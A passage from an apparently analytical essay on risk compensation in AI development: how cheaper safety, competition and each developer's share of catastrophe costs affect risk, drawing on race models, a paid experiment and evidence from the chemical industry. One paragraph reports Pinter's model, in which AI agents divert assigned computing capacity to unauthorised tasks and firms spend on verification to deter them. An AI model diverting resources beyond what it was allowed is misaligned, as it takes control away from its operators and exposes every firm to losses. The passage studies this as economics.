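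Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for competing companies in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation made into an interactive web app. A curve in the model shows the highest performance companies can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so companies can make a system safer without losing performance. They can also trade some of the added safety for more performance, and competition can lead them to trade away all of it. Deployed systems could then be just as risky as before, even years after every company has adopted the breakthrough.

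Companies that care little about safety may already operate at the performance ceiling, where more performance is too expensive. If they are, any safety improvement reduces risk. More careful companies operate below the ceiling and may use small safety improvements to increase performance. Total safety rises only once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the ceiling too. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious.

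Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that an improvement would raise total risk. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. The one-developer example has no competition, but it assumes that better technology reduces risk by the same proportion however powerful the system is. The group also notes that worrying risk compensation can occur without competition, and that harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation make it more likely.

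Safety research could raise the performance ceiling by leading to new technologies. Companies would then trade some of the added safety for higher performance, though Modeling Cooperation expects less of this than when companies operate far below the ceiling. In the one-developer example, if the ceiling rose from 1 to 2 while A doubled, the risk would stay at 25% and society would gain $0.75 billion instead of $2.9 billion.

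Other race models disagree about how much of the safety gain competition offsets. In Gan's calibrated model of a race between laboratories, faster racing offsets 26–34% of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although racing can remain an equilibrium. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and a firm that has gone too far can pause until safety catches up. Faster safety progress shortens the pause, so a firm loses less by holding back.

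It is hard to say how close actual companies are to the ceiling. A reader of Trammell's post doubted that AI companies were showing "meaningful restraint", and argued that safety work has no such side effect on companies already moving as fast as they can. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time but thought there was a good chance that would change. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development to give safety research time to catch up, and that the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support. Companies that acted on this would move below the ceiling. If they planned to speed up again as safety improved, better safety techniques would lead them to build more powerful systems.

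### Techniques and decisions that limit the response

Whether a technique leads the developer to build a much more powerful system depends on how much it reduces the risk of powerful systems. Doubling A from 4 to 8 takes 12.5 percentage points off the risk of a system with a performance of 1 and 37.5 points off the risk of one with a performance of 3. The risk therefore falls most for the systems the developer was afraid to build. Suppose a different technique took 12.5 points off the risk of every system (or all of it, if the risk was smaller than that). The developer with a share of 1/11 would then raise performance only from 1 to 1.25. The risk would fall from 25% to about 19%, and social value would improve from −$4.75 billion to −$3.1 billion.

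Based on this kind of comparison, Trammell would favour, other things being equal, work on the medium-capability systems that companies will deploy anyway over work that mainly makes the most capable systems safe enough to deploy. He also favours areas where companies would take a long time to respond by increasing capability, because risk is lower in the meantime.

A developer that chooses safety and power together can behave much like one that chooses only power. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Wider deployment makes a breach both more likely and more damaging. In an example with invented values for Choi's formulas (capability 4 and organisational readiness 5), better containment cuts the damage from a breach at any given scale of deployment by three quarters, from 4 to 1 in the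 model's units. The company responds by tripling its deployment and leaves its security spending unchanged. The chance of a breach doubles from 25% to 50%, and the company's own expected loss rises from 8 to 12, yet its profit rises from 2 to 18.

If the company bears 20% of the total loss, outsiders suffer four times what it suffers, and the extra harm to them cancels its extra profit. If it bears less than 20%, better containment leaves society worse off. Choi shows that when outsiders bear part of the loss, the socially best level of deployment is never higher than the level the company chooses.

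Wider use can increase accidents even when each use becomes safer. In an extension of Tsoy's model of everyday errors, safety investment reduces the harm from each unit sold, but it also makes units cheaper to supply, so firms sell more. The number of accidents can increase or decrease, depending on how far costs can fall.

Some developers may not optimise like this. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that makes concessions, up to a fixed total cost, to safety-minded employees who might otherwise quit. The employees choose the measures that reduce risk most for that cost. Because this total is fixed, a cheaper technique leads to more safety. This no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators or the public. The company then adopts whatever satisfies them, and may not use a cheap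 and effective technique that they haven't asked for.

Governments could also limit the power of AI systems directly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits every firm. Each investor treats that probability as given, so firms can install too much capacity. Spending more on verification weakens the agents' incentive to divert, but may not help people if capacity stays the same. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores that incentive. A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can raise welfare. But in Pinter's two-sector example, firms install too little capacity in one sector, so a general limit could be a mistake.

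Another kind of limit is a legal ceiling that rises over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses an irreversible technology that people learn about both by using it and by waiting. It proves that speed limits that adapt to what people learn work well across different firms' preferences and ways of learning. A regulator could presumably set such limits without knowing each firm's share of the harm. In the one-developer example with A at 8 and a share of 1/11, a legal limit of 1 on performance would cut society's expected loss from $6.375 billion to $1.875 billion. A complete ban would cut it to zero, and society would not benefit from a system with a performance of 1 until A exceeded 23.

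## What if the catastrophe harms only the developer that caused it?

When a catastrophe harms only the developer that caused it, cheaper safety mostly saves that developer money. Because it bears all the harm, a developer with no rivals to worry about already buys all the safety worth having. In the earlier worked example, the developer's lower spending on safety accounted for about three-quarters of society's gain from halving the price of safety.

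Few serious accidents would harm only the developer. But harm to customers can have nearly the same effect if the developer bears the loss through lower prices and lost sales.

### How harm to customers comes back

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product is worth $100 to each customer but has a 1% chance of doing that customer $1,000 of damage. A customer who knows this expects to lose $10, so will pay at most $90. If a fix costing $6 per customer removes the danger, the developer can charge $10 more, so it buys the fix, which is also the best choice for society.

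If customers notice only a fifth of the danger, they will pay $98 for the unsafe product. The fix now adds only $2 to the price, so the developer declines it. The developer effectively bears 20% of the harm, unless injured customers can also sue. A cheaper fix would then do more than save money, because at $1.50 the developer would buy it and prevent $10 of expected harm.

Tsoy models a longer chain, using the example of travel agencies that buy access to a language model for their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a penalty. The model's provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model because that model is worth more to them. The two sides bargain over the fee, so the provider keeps only part of the added value. With a flat subscription and equal bargaining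 power, it keeps half, as if it bore half of the agencies' accident costs. The provider may therefore invest too little in safety, even when the agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more.

Customers can learn which products to avoid by seeing everyday errors of the kind Tsoy models. They have much less evidence for judging which products might cause a catastrophe that has never happened.

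Studies of share prices suggest that investors do little to punish companies for hurting people who aren't their customers. Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, found no significant overall response from investors to such events and concluded that firms suffer only for actions that harm customers or suppliers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, did find that firms lost market value after breaking environmental laws, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so damage to reputation explains little of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. None of these results directly measures what a company loses when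 it injures its customers, and Jones and Rubin based that part of their conclusion on a contrast with other research.

Some harms from AI fall outside this channel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that help people make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims aren't the system's customers, and the customers may want the very images that harm the victims.

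### Shares above 100%

When a developer fails, its rivals may pick up some of its business. Suppose an accident costs a developer $10 billion in lost profit, its rivals gain $4 billion, and nobody else is affected. The total harm, D, is $6 billion, so the developer's share is 167%.

A safety programme that lowers the probability of this accident by five percentage points is worth $500 million to the developer but only $300 million to society. At $400 million, the developer buys it, although society would be better off if it didn't. If the price falls to $250 million, the developer still buys it, so the only gain is the $150 million saved.

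Tsoy's model contains a formal case of this. A firm's profit falls when its own costs rise, and increases when its rivals' costs rise. Let m be the number of firms and γ the similarity of their products, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). An increase in one firm's accident costs lowers its own profit by

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much as it lowers the profit of the whole industry. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.3, which amounts to a share of 233%. Competing firms in the model therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit.

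Society includes customers as well as the industry, and customers also lose when a firm's costs rise, because they pay more and buy less. Including that loss lowers the share in this example to 93%, and it rises back above 100% only with eight or more firms. This calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so the true share would be even lower.

In the one-developer model with a fixed product, society gains least from a small cut in the price of safety when the developer's share of catastrophe costs, α, is exactly 1, so that private and social risk coincide. It gains somewhat more when the share is higher or lower. In the worked example, halving the price is worth $4.4 billion at a share of 2, compared with $4.2 billion at a share of 1. A developer with the larger share was already spending more on safety, so it saves more when the price falls. These savings make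 up $3.9 billion of the $4.4 billion.

### Why a contest can erode safety anyway

So far, rivalry has made developers more careful, because an accident would hand business to their competitors. But rivalry can also make developers reckless, even if an accident harms only the developer that causes it.

A developer that takes a risk to gain speed raises its own chance of winning the race and lowers everyone else's. If a catastrophe harms only the developer that caused it, that developer bears all the harm from an accident, but it still ignores what its rivals lose when it wins. The race is then similar to an auction for a $100 prize in which everyone pays what they bid, whether or not they win. Nobody pays for anyone else's bid, but together the bidders can use up most of the prize's value trying to beat one another. Developers in the race risk harm to themselves instead of spending money.

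The pressure is greatest when a little more speed strongly affects who wins. It is weak when luck decides the outcome, or when one developer is so far ahead that extra effort would not change the result.

In a well-known example used by the economist Thomas Schelling, ice hockey players invariably skated without helmets when left to themselves, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring them (Taipei Times, 2005). Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, according to a magazine report quoted in Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Vanity and fear of ridicule also played a part. A rule would remove the disadvantage by putting helmets on everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a comparable problem for AI companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release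 for more testing.

### A race with a personal setback

In the main version of Han and colleagues' race model, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk. Two developers each need W rounds of work to achieve supremacy in some area of AI, which brings a prize B. In each round, a developer can play safe at a cost c, or play unsafe at no cost and move s times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. Each round, they also divide market income b in proportion to their speeds.

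A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. One that plays unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

In a short race with a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a setback risk of 60%, two safe developers each earn an average of 50 per round from the prize. If one of them switches to unsafe play, it finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize. It then earns 150 per round, or 60 after allowing for the risk of a setback, and its safe rival gets nothing. If both play unsafe, each earns 30. Unsafe play therefore pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers end up with 30 instead of 50.

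In a short race, developers as a group do better by playing safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. Han and colleagues predict what developers will do by modeling a population whose members tend to copy whoever earns more. In this model, safe play has the advantage only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, so between 33% and 78% developers take risks that leave all of them worse off. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the careful ones.

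**The cost of safety, c, appears in neither threshold.** In the simulations it is 1 per round, which hardly matters next to a prize worth tens per round. Cheaper safety changes behaviour in a short race only if it saves time. If better techniques cut the speed advantage of unsafe play from 50% to 20%, the upper threshold falls from 78% to 72%. A developer with a 1% speed advantage would still win the entire prize, so the threshold stays at about 67% or higher until the advantage disappears. If precautions took no extra time, the developers would tie, and skipping precautions would no longer help anyone win.

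Better safety technology can even leave the developers worse off. Suppose a new technique lowers the setback risk of unsafe play from 80% to 70%. The developers played safe at 80% and earned 50 per round from the prize, but at 70% they play unsafe and earn 22.5. A lone developer with a full share would cause such a loss only if it misjudged the risk, but rivals can cause one even though each bears all the harm from its own setbacks.

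In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers care about their income in each round and therefore about the cost of safety. Suppose market income is 4 per round, safety costs 1, unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast and nobody monitors the developers. Developers that always play safe then have the advantage over those that never do if the setback risk is above 64%. Halving the cost of safety lowers this threshold to 41%.

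At a setback risk of 55%, for example, making safety cheaper moves developers from unsafe to safe play and raises each one's average income from 0.9 to 1.5 per round. A rule that made everyone play safe at the old cost would have raised it to 1.0, so most of the gain still comes from the lower cost of safety.

Some developers might start safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. They have the advantage over developers that always play unsafe at any setback risk above 25%. At the old cost of safety, however, unsafe play is better for the developers as a group until the risk reaches 50%. Han and colleagues therefore argue that long races may need more risk-taking. That conclusion would not apply if the setback also hurt the public.

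The model also includes a simple way for a developer's unsafe practices to hurt it through its customers. In each round there is some chance that people discover these practices and refuse to use the developer's product, so it loses that round's income. With the long-race numbers above, a 50% chance of discovery gives developers that always play safe the advantage over those that never do, whatever the setback risk. In a short race, the chance of discovery makes almost no difference, because a developer can lose some customers and still win the prize.

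These results assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few developers compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races. It barely changed in networks where every developer had the same number of rivals, so the uneven connections seem to cause the drop.

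### How people behave in such a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online for money. Their main regressions cover 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player's company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If both played safe, each earned 1 unit, worth two pence. If both played unsafe, each earned 2 units. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6.

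The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and this was multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe.

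The table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, from two simple strategies.

| Player's strategy, and opponent's | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, against always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, against always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

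Two unsafe players do much worse than two safe ones when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. But a player who expects an unsafe opponent still earns slightly more by playing unsafe, even at 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, with participants in both groups choosing unsafe play 56% of the time from the second round on. The researchers also could not predict unsafe play from how much risk participants accepted in a separate gambling task.

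The lack of a difference is somewhat surprising, because the incentives do change. Among four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han analysed, always playing unsafe is an equilibrium at 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an unsafe opponent stays half a step behind, loses the race, and so avoids the setback.

Participants in the 10% group played unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The researchers added this group later, after participants didn't behave as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play between the 10% group and the others was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

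The opponent's previous move was a better guide to behaviour. In one of the main regressions, a participant's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round. The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after their registered predictions had failed. In another regression, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to unsafe play than others, the association was less than half as strong and just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect these differences between pairs.

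The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just played safe, a participant who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe play. But this result was barely significant, and only when the regression included each participant's first move. If the participant had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. In a simpler regression, participants who were ahead played unsafe a little more often overall, if anything.

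The experiment offers some evidence that a larger private risk doesn't necessarily make competitors more careful. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Fernández Domingos and Han changed the probability of a private loss, not the developer's share of a wider harm. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so that player's share of the harm was 100% in all three groups. The cost of playing safe was also the same throughout, so the study didn't test the effect of cheaper safety.

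## What if it harms every competing developer?

If a catastrophe would harm N developers in the same position equally, each would bear 1/N of the industry's loss. Each developer therefore gives the risk it creates only 1/N of the weight that the industry as a whole would.

Suppose five laboratories each have $200 billion at stake, and an accident at any of them would wipe out all $1,000 billion. If one laboratory takes a shortcut that raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point, the industry's expected loss rises by $10 billion, but the laboratory's own expected loss rises by only $2 billion.

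With the exponential curve from the one-developer model, k = 1 and safety effort at $2 billion a unit, each of the five laboratories stops adding effort when its own risk reaches 1%, so together they leave a risk of about 5%. A single owner of all five would reduce each laboratory's risk to 0.2%, or about 1% in total. Halving the price of safety halves both totals, which removes 2.5 percentage points of risk when the laboratories are separate and 0.5 points when they have one owner. The difference comes entirely from the share of catastrophe costs each owner bears, because no laboratory in this example gains from being faster than the others.

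### Do accidents really hurt rivals?

The chemical industry offers some evidence on whether an accident costs a company's rivals more than they gain by picking up its customers. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000. They compared companies' share prices over the five days after each accident with the prices expected had it not happened.

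On average, the company that had the accident lost about 1.4% of its value. Before December 1984, other companies in the same line of business lost about 0.3%. That month, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the next five years other companies lost an average of about 1.1% per accident. The industry's trade association then introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety codes and public outreach, and other companies' losses became negligible.

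In an industry of ten equally large companies, these averages imply that the responsible company would bear roughly a third of the joint loss before Bhopal and an eighth just after it. If the loss fell equally on all ten, each would bear a tenth. These figures are rough because the 1.4% is an average over the whole period, and share prices leave out the harm to workers and neighbours.

After Responsible Care began, the share of losses borne by the company that had the accident would have been close to 100%, but this needn't have made any company more careful. Barnett and King cite earlier studies in which members of the programme reduced pollution no faster than other companies. They suspect that members limited the damage to the industry by being more open about their plants and accidents. If so, the share rose because rivals lost less, and the company's own loss gave it no new reason to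 prevent accidents.

Other industries show similar effects. Barnett and King mention research finding that General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute described each operator as "a hostage of each other licensee". The operators also insure one another.

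### What a month of delay is worth

Gan gives a numerical model of an AI race between three laboratories, in which a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three have at stake. The laboratories start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and try to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses a fixed fraction for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A laboratory that puts half of its computing power into capabilities research needs 18 months to get there.

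Since safety effort is fixed, the laboratories can reduce the danger only by going more slowly. Delay gives safety research more time, and a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. But delay also means the laboratories spend more months running systems that are already dangerous.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−H). The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers H. At full speed, this is 0.083, enough to reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. A month is worth less to laboratories that are already going slowly.

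Lowering H by 0.01 raises a laboratory's expected payoff by about 1%, so the benefit of delay and the loss from it can be measured in the same units. The laboratories keep slowing down until the benefit of another month's delay no longer exceeds the loss. The value at which they stop is the hurdle, which depends on who decides and what they compete for.

Suppose a common rule sets the same research fraction for every laboratory. Each month of delay reduces the value of the commercial prize to the laboratories by 0.25%, because they prefer to be paid sooner. They lose nothing else as a group, because one of them will win the prize however fast they go. They therefore slow down until the benefit of another month's delay falls to 0.25%.

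Suppose each of the three laboratories chooses its own delay, and a lottery awards the prize, so being faster doesn't help. Each month of delay still costs a laboratory 0.25%. The delay makes all three safer, but the laboratory counts only its own third of the benefit, so it stops delaying when another month's benefit to all three combined falls to 0.75%.

In a contest, delaying also lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. Gan assumes that the prize is half the total value at stake and that a year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A laboratory that falls a month behind then loses 2.5% on top of the 0.25%. Because it counts only a third of the benefit of delay, it waits only if a month's delay is worth three times the total loss, or 8.3%.

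| Who decides, and for what | Danger each laboratory counts | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capabilities | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laboratories, contest | One third | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Separate laboratories, contest | All that it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Separate laboratories, no contest | One third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | All | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

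Under the common rule, which is close to a pause, the laboratories take 69 months to finish instead of 18. Raising each laboratory's share of catastrophe costs from a third to 1 lowers risk by about 6 percentage points without a contest and 42 points with one. A laboratory with a low share discounts the danger of everything it does to get ahead, so a low share raises risk most when getting ahead is valuable.

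Laboratories could also reach the common-rule pace by publishing every capability finding immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each one's research would bring both success and danger forward for everyone, so each laboratory would weigh the two in the same proportion as the industry would. Gan notes that late publication and private research would weaken this effect, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings.

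### Doubling the yield of safety research

Gan also varies how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. When a month produces more, safety is cheaper because the same spending reduces risk further. Varying this therefore directly tests the claim that cheaper safety helps most where developers bear the least harm.

| Yield of safety research | Risk in a race | Risk without the contest | Risk under a common rule |
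|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 11.8% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times baseline | 66.1% | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 59.1% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Twice baseline | 44.0% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| Fall from doubling, in percentage points | 31.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

**Doubling the yield of safety research removes about 40% of the risk in all three cases, but far more percentage points in the race.** Laboratories in the race count less of the danger than those under the common rule, and they also compete for a prize. The case without a contest differs from the common rule only in how much of the danger each laboratory counts. The better research removes 4.7 points of risk without a contest, where each laboratory counts a third of the danger, and 2.3 points under the common rule, where each counts all of it.

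The claim therefore holds in Gan's model for the same reason as under the exponential curve. The percentage reduction in risk is the same whatever the developer's share, but a lower share leaves more risk to reduce. The share has a weaker effect in Gan's model, where a developer with a one-third share leaves about twice the risk of one with a full share, compared with three times under the exponential curve. Gan gives no doubled-yield figure for a contest in which each laboratory counts all the danger it adds, so the effect of the share during a race is untested.

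Under the common rule, the laboratories use part of the improvement to finish sooner. They raise the share of computing power used for capabilities from 0.06% to 1.96%, which cuts the time needed from 69 months to about 40 by Gan's arrival-date formula. When time counts as well as survival, doubling the yield raises the laboratories' joint expected payoff by about 8% of the total stake under the common rule and 30% in the race. The gain is still larger in the race, but by a factor of about four rather than thirteen.

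Racing laboratories also speed up when the yield rises. If it rose by a quarter and they kept half of their computing power on capabilities, risk would fall to 63%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher yields, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. The percentage cancelled is largest when the yield is 1.5 times the baseline. At twice the baseline, laboratories already put 95% of their computing power into capabilities, which is the ceiling. Without that ceiling, faster racing might have cancelled more of the gain.

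Requiring more safety work has a similar effect to making that work better. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, risk would fall from 75% to 54% in the race, from 11.8% to 8.2% without the contest, and from 5.8% to 4.1% under the common rule. Gan uses these figures to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can lower risk without removing the reason to race. If one laboratory alone adopted the common-rule pace, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and risk would be 57%.

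### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Removing the contest alone lowers it to about 10%, and making each laboratory count all the danger it adds lowers it to about 8%. The laboratories' low share of the harm therefore matters slightly more than the contest at 25%, though the contest matters more at 75%.

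If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, because laboratories would put more than half of their computing power into capabilities even without a contest. Gan reports median risk estimates of 5–10% in surveys of AI researchers, although estimates that assume a full-speed race should be higher than general ones.

No data determine how strongly speed affects winning, so Gan chose the value that makes racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capabilities. The baseline yield of safety research comes from another judgment in the same scenario, that a strict safety regime would cut risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research yields only three quarters as much, racing laboratories go as fast as they can and risk is 89%. They rush partly because waiting then teaches them less about safety.

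The model's most important simplification is probably that it fixes the amount of safety effort. When safety research becomes more productive, a real laboratory could do more of it or decide that it already does enough. Simply letting laboratories choose wouldn't work, because they earn nothing in the model from serving customers and would move that computing power into safety. The results therefore show how laboratories adjust their speed when safety research improves, but not how they adjust their safety effort.

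### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Each of Gan's laboratories adds some danger of its own, but in other situations the most reckless developer may determine the danger for everybody. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives the example of physicists who worried during the Second World War that a sufficiently powerful atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill both sides, whoever built it.

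In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and the player more likely to win. But if anyone crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the same loss.

A player with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them to the rival's level without adding any danger, because the rival's looser restrictions already create that danger. So all players end up with equally loose restrictions, and the player that values winning most determines how loose these can stay without someone loosening further. It is also always possible that every player drops all restrictions, because a player that kept some would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

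Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. Let π be the value of winning, as a fraction of what a player would lose in a catastrophe. Let β be the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a technological lead affects who wins. The lowest risk that N players can sustain is

risk = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)βπ)].

If winning is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and β is 3, two players accept a risk of 6.7%. If β is 30, they accept 42%. Both would suffer the whole loss, and both value winning far less than survival, but each fears that a slightly bolder rival will take the prize. If the contest is decisive enough, they drop all restrictions. (A large direct cost of building more powerful technology could still hold them back.)

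Players are more careful when there are more of them. With ten players instead of two, the risk falls from 6.7% to 2.6% in the first example and from 42% to 21% in the second. Each player's own loss is as large as before, even though its share of the joint loss drops from a half to a tenth. A small lead is also less likely to beat everyone else.

In Gan's baseline, adding laboratories has the opposite effect, raising the risk from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan keeps the industry's total danger at any given speed the same when laboratories join, so each laboratory contributes a smaller part of it. Speeding up then adds less danger, which gives each laboratory less reason to hold back. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a player that goes further than the rest faces the whole increase in danger. Whether having more developers is more dangerous therefore depends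 on how their risks combine.

In Polborn's example, a safety technique that halves the danger at every level of looseness may not reduce the risk, because the players respond by loosening their restrictions twice as far. The risk falls only if they have no restrictions left to loosen. Suppose unrestricted technology carries a 30% risk. Two players who would accept a 42% risk are already using it, so the technique cuts their risk to 15%. Two players who would accept only 6.7% loosen their restrictions until the risk is back at 6.7%.

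Cheaper safety helps the reckless pair more than the careful pair. Although this resembles the central claim, the share of the loss can't explain the difference, because each player bears half of the joint loss in both pairs. The pairs differ in how decisive their contest is.

### Which developer should get the subsidy?

Developers that share a catastrophe may have different amounts to lose. Jensen and colleagues examine subsidies for computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only when the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger from higher performance. If danger rises steeply enough with performance, raising the price of computing power is better for safety.

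A disaster might harm one developer twice as much as the other. In that case, a subsidy that halves the price of computing power for just one of them often does more for safety if it goes to the developer with less to lose. That developer is quicker to sacrifice safety when it falls behind, but the subsidy gives it a lead, so it can spend more on safety. The more cautious developer doesn't sacrifice as much safety to keep up. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, its rival sacrifices more safety, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for the added danger.

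This fits the idea that assistance is worth most to developers with little at stake, but the subsidy works differently, by reducing the pressure on the developer most likely to give in to it. In another set of simulations, however, safety work was ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, and subsidising the more cautious developer was better if higher performance made safety much harder to achieve.

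Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but didn't prove them. They also found that a large enough subsidy to either developer brings the probability of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because the other developer can no longer compete. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely by bringing the two developers closer together.

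A subsidy for computing power also differs from cheaper safety. *Safety and performance with competing managers* describes a simpler version of the model in which safety work alone becomes more productive. The competitors then produce more safety but also put some of their savings into performance. When performance work alone becomes more productive, performance rises and safety doesn't change. A competitor that put those savings into safety would protect its rival as much as itself, while the rival could use its own savings to get ahead.

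### When others' carelessness discourages care

A developer may have less reason to be careful if other developers are careless, because their accidents could ruin it anyway. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study this problem using airlines that must decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

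Their numerical example has two airlines and deliberately large risks. On any trip, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a 10% chance of passing on a bag that destroys one of the other airline's planes. Either event costs the victim 1,000, and a second bomb would do no further damage. Screening costs 185.

Screening is worth 200 to an airline (20% of 1,000) if the other airline also screens its bags, but only 180 if the other doesn't, because there is then a 10% chance that a transferred bag will destroy the plane anyway. At a price of 185, each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to do so. Each pays 185 if both screen and has an expected loss of 280 if neither does, so both are better off if both screen, but neither gains by screening alone.

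If the price falls from 185 to 179, screening is worth more than its price whatever the other airline does, so both adopt it. If neither was screening before, the price cut of 6 reduces each airline's costs by 101. If the price instead falls from 199 to 181, airlines that expect each other not to screen still don't screen, and airlines that were already screening save only 18 each. The developer's share of the harm is the same in each case, so it doesn't determine which of these happens. That depends on whether the price falls far enough for each airline to screen even if the other doesn't.

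Subsidising one airline would be enough. If it could buy screening for 179, it would do so, and screening would then be worth 200 to its rival, which would pay the full 185. In a larger group, changing the behaviour of a few members may similarly tip all the others. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that the smallest set of members that can tip the group is also the cheapest to persuade.

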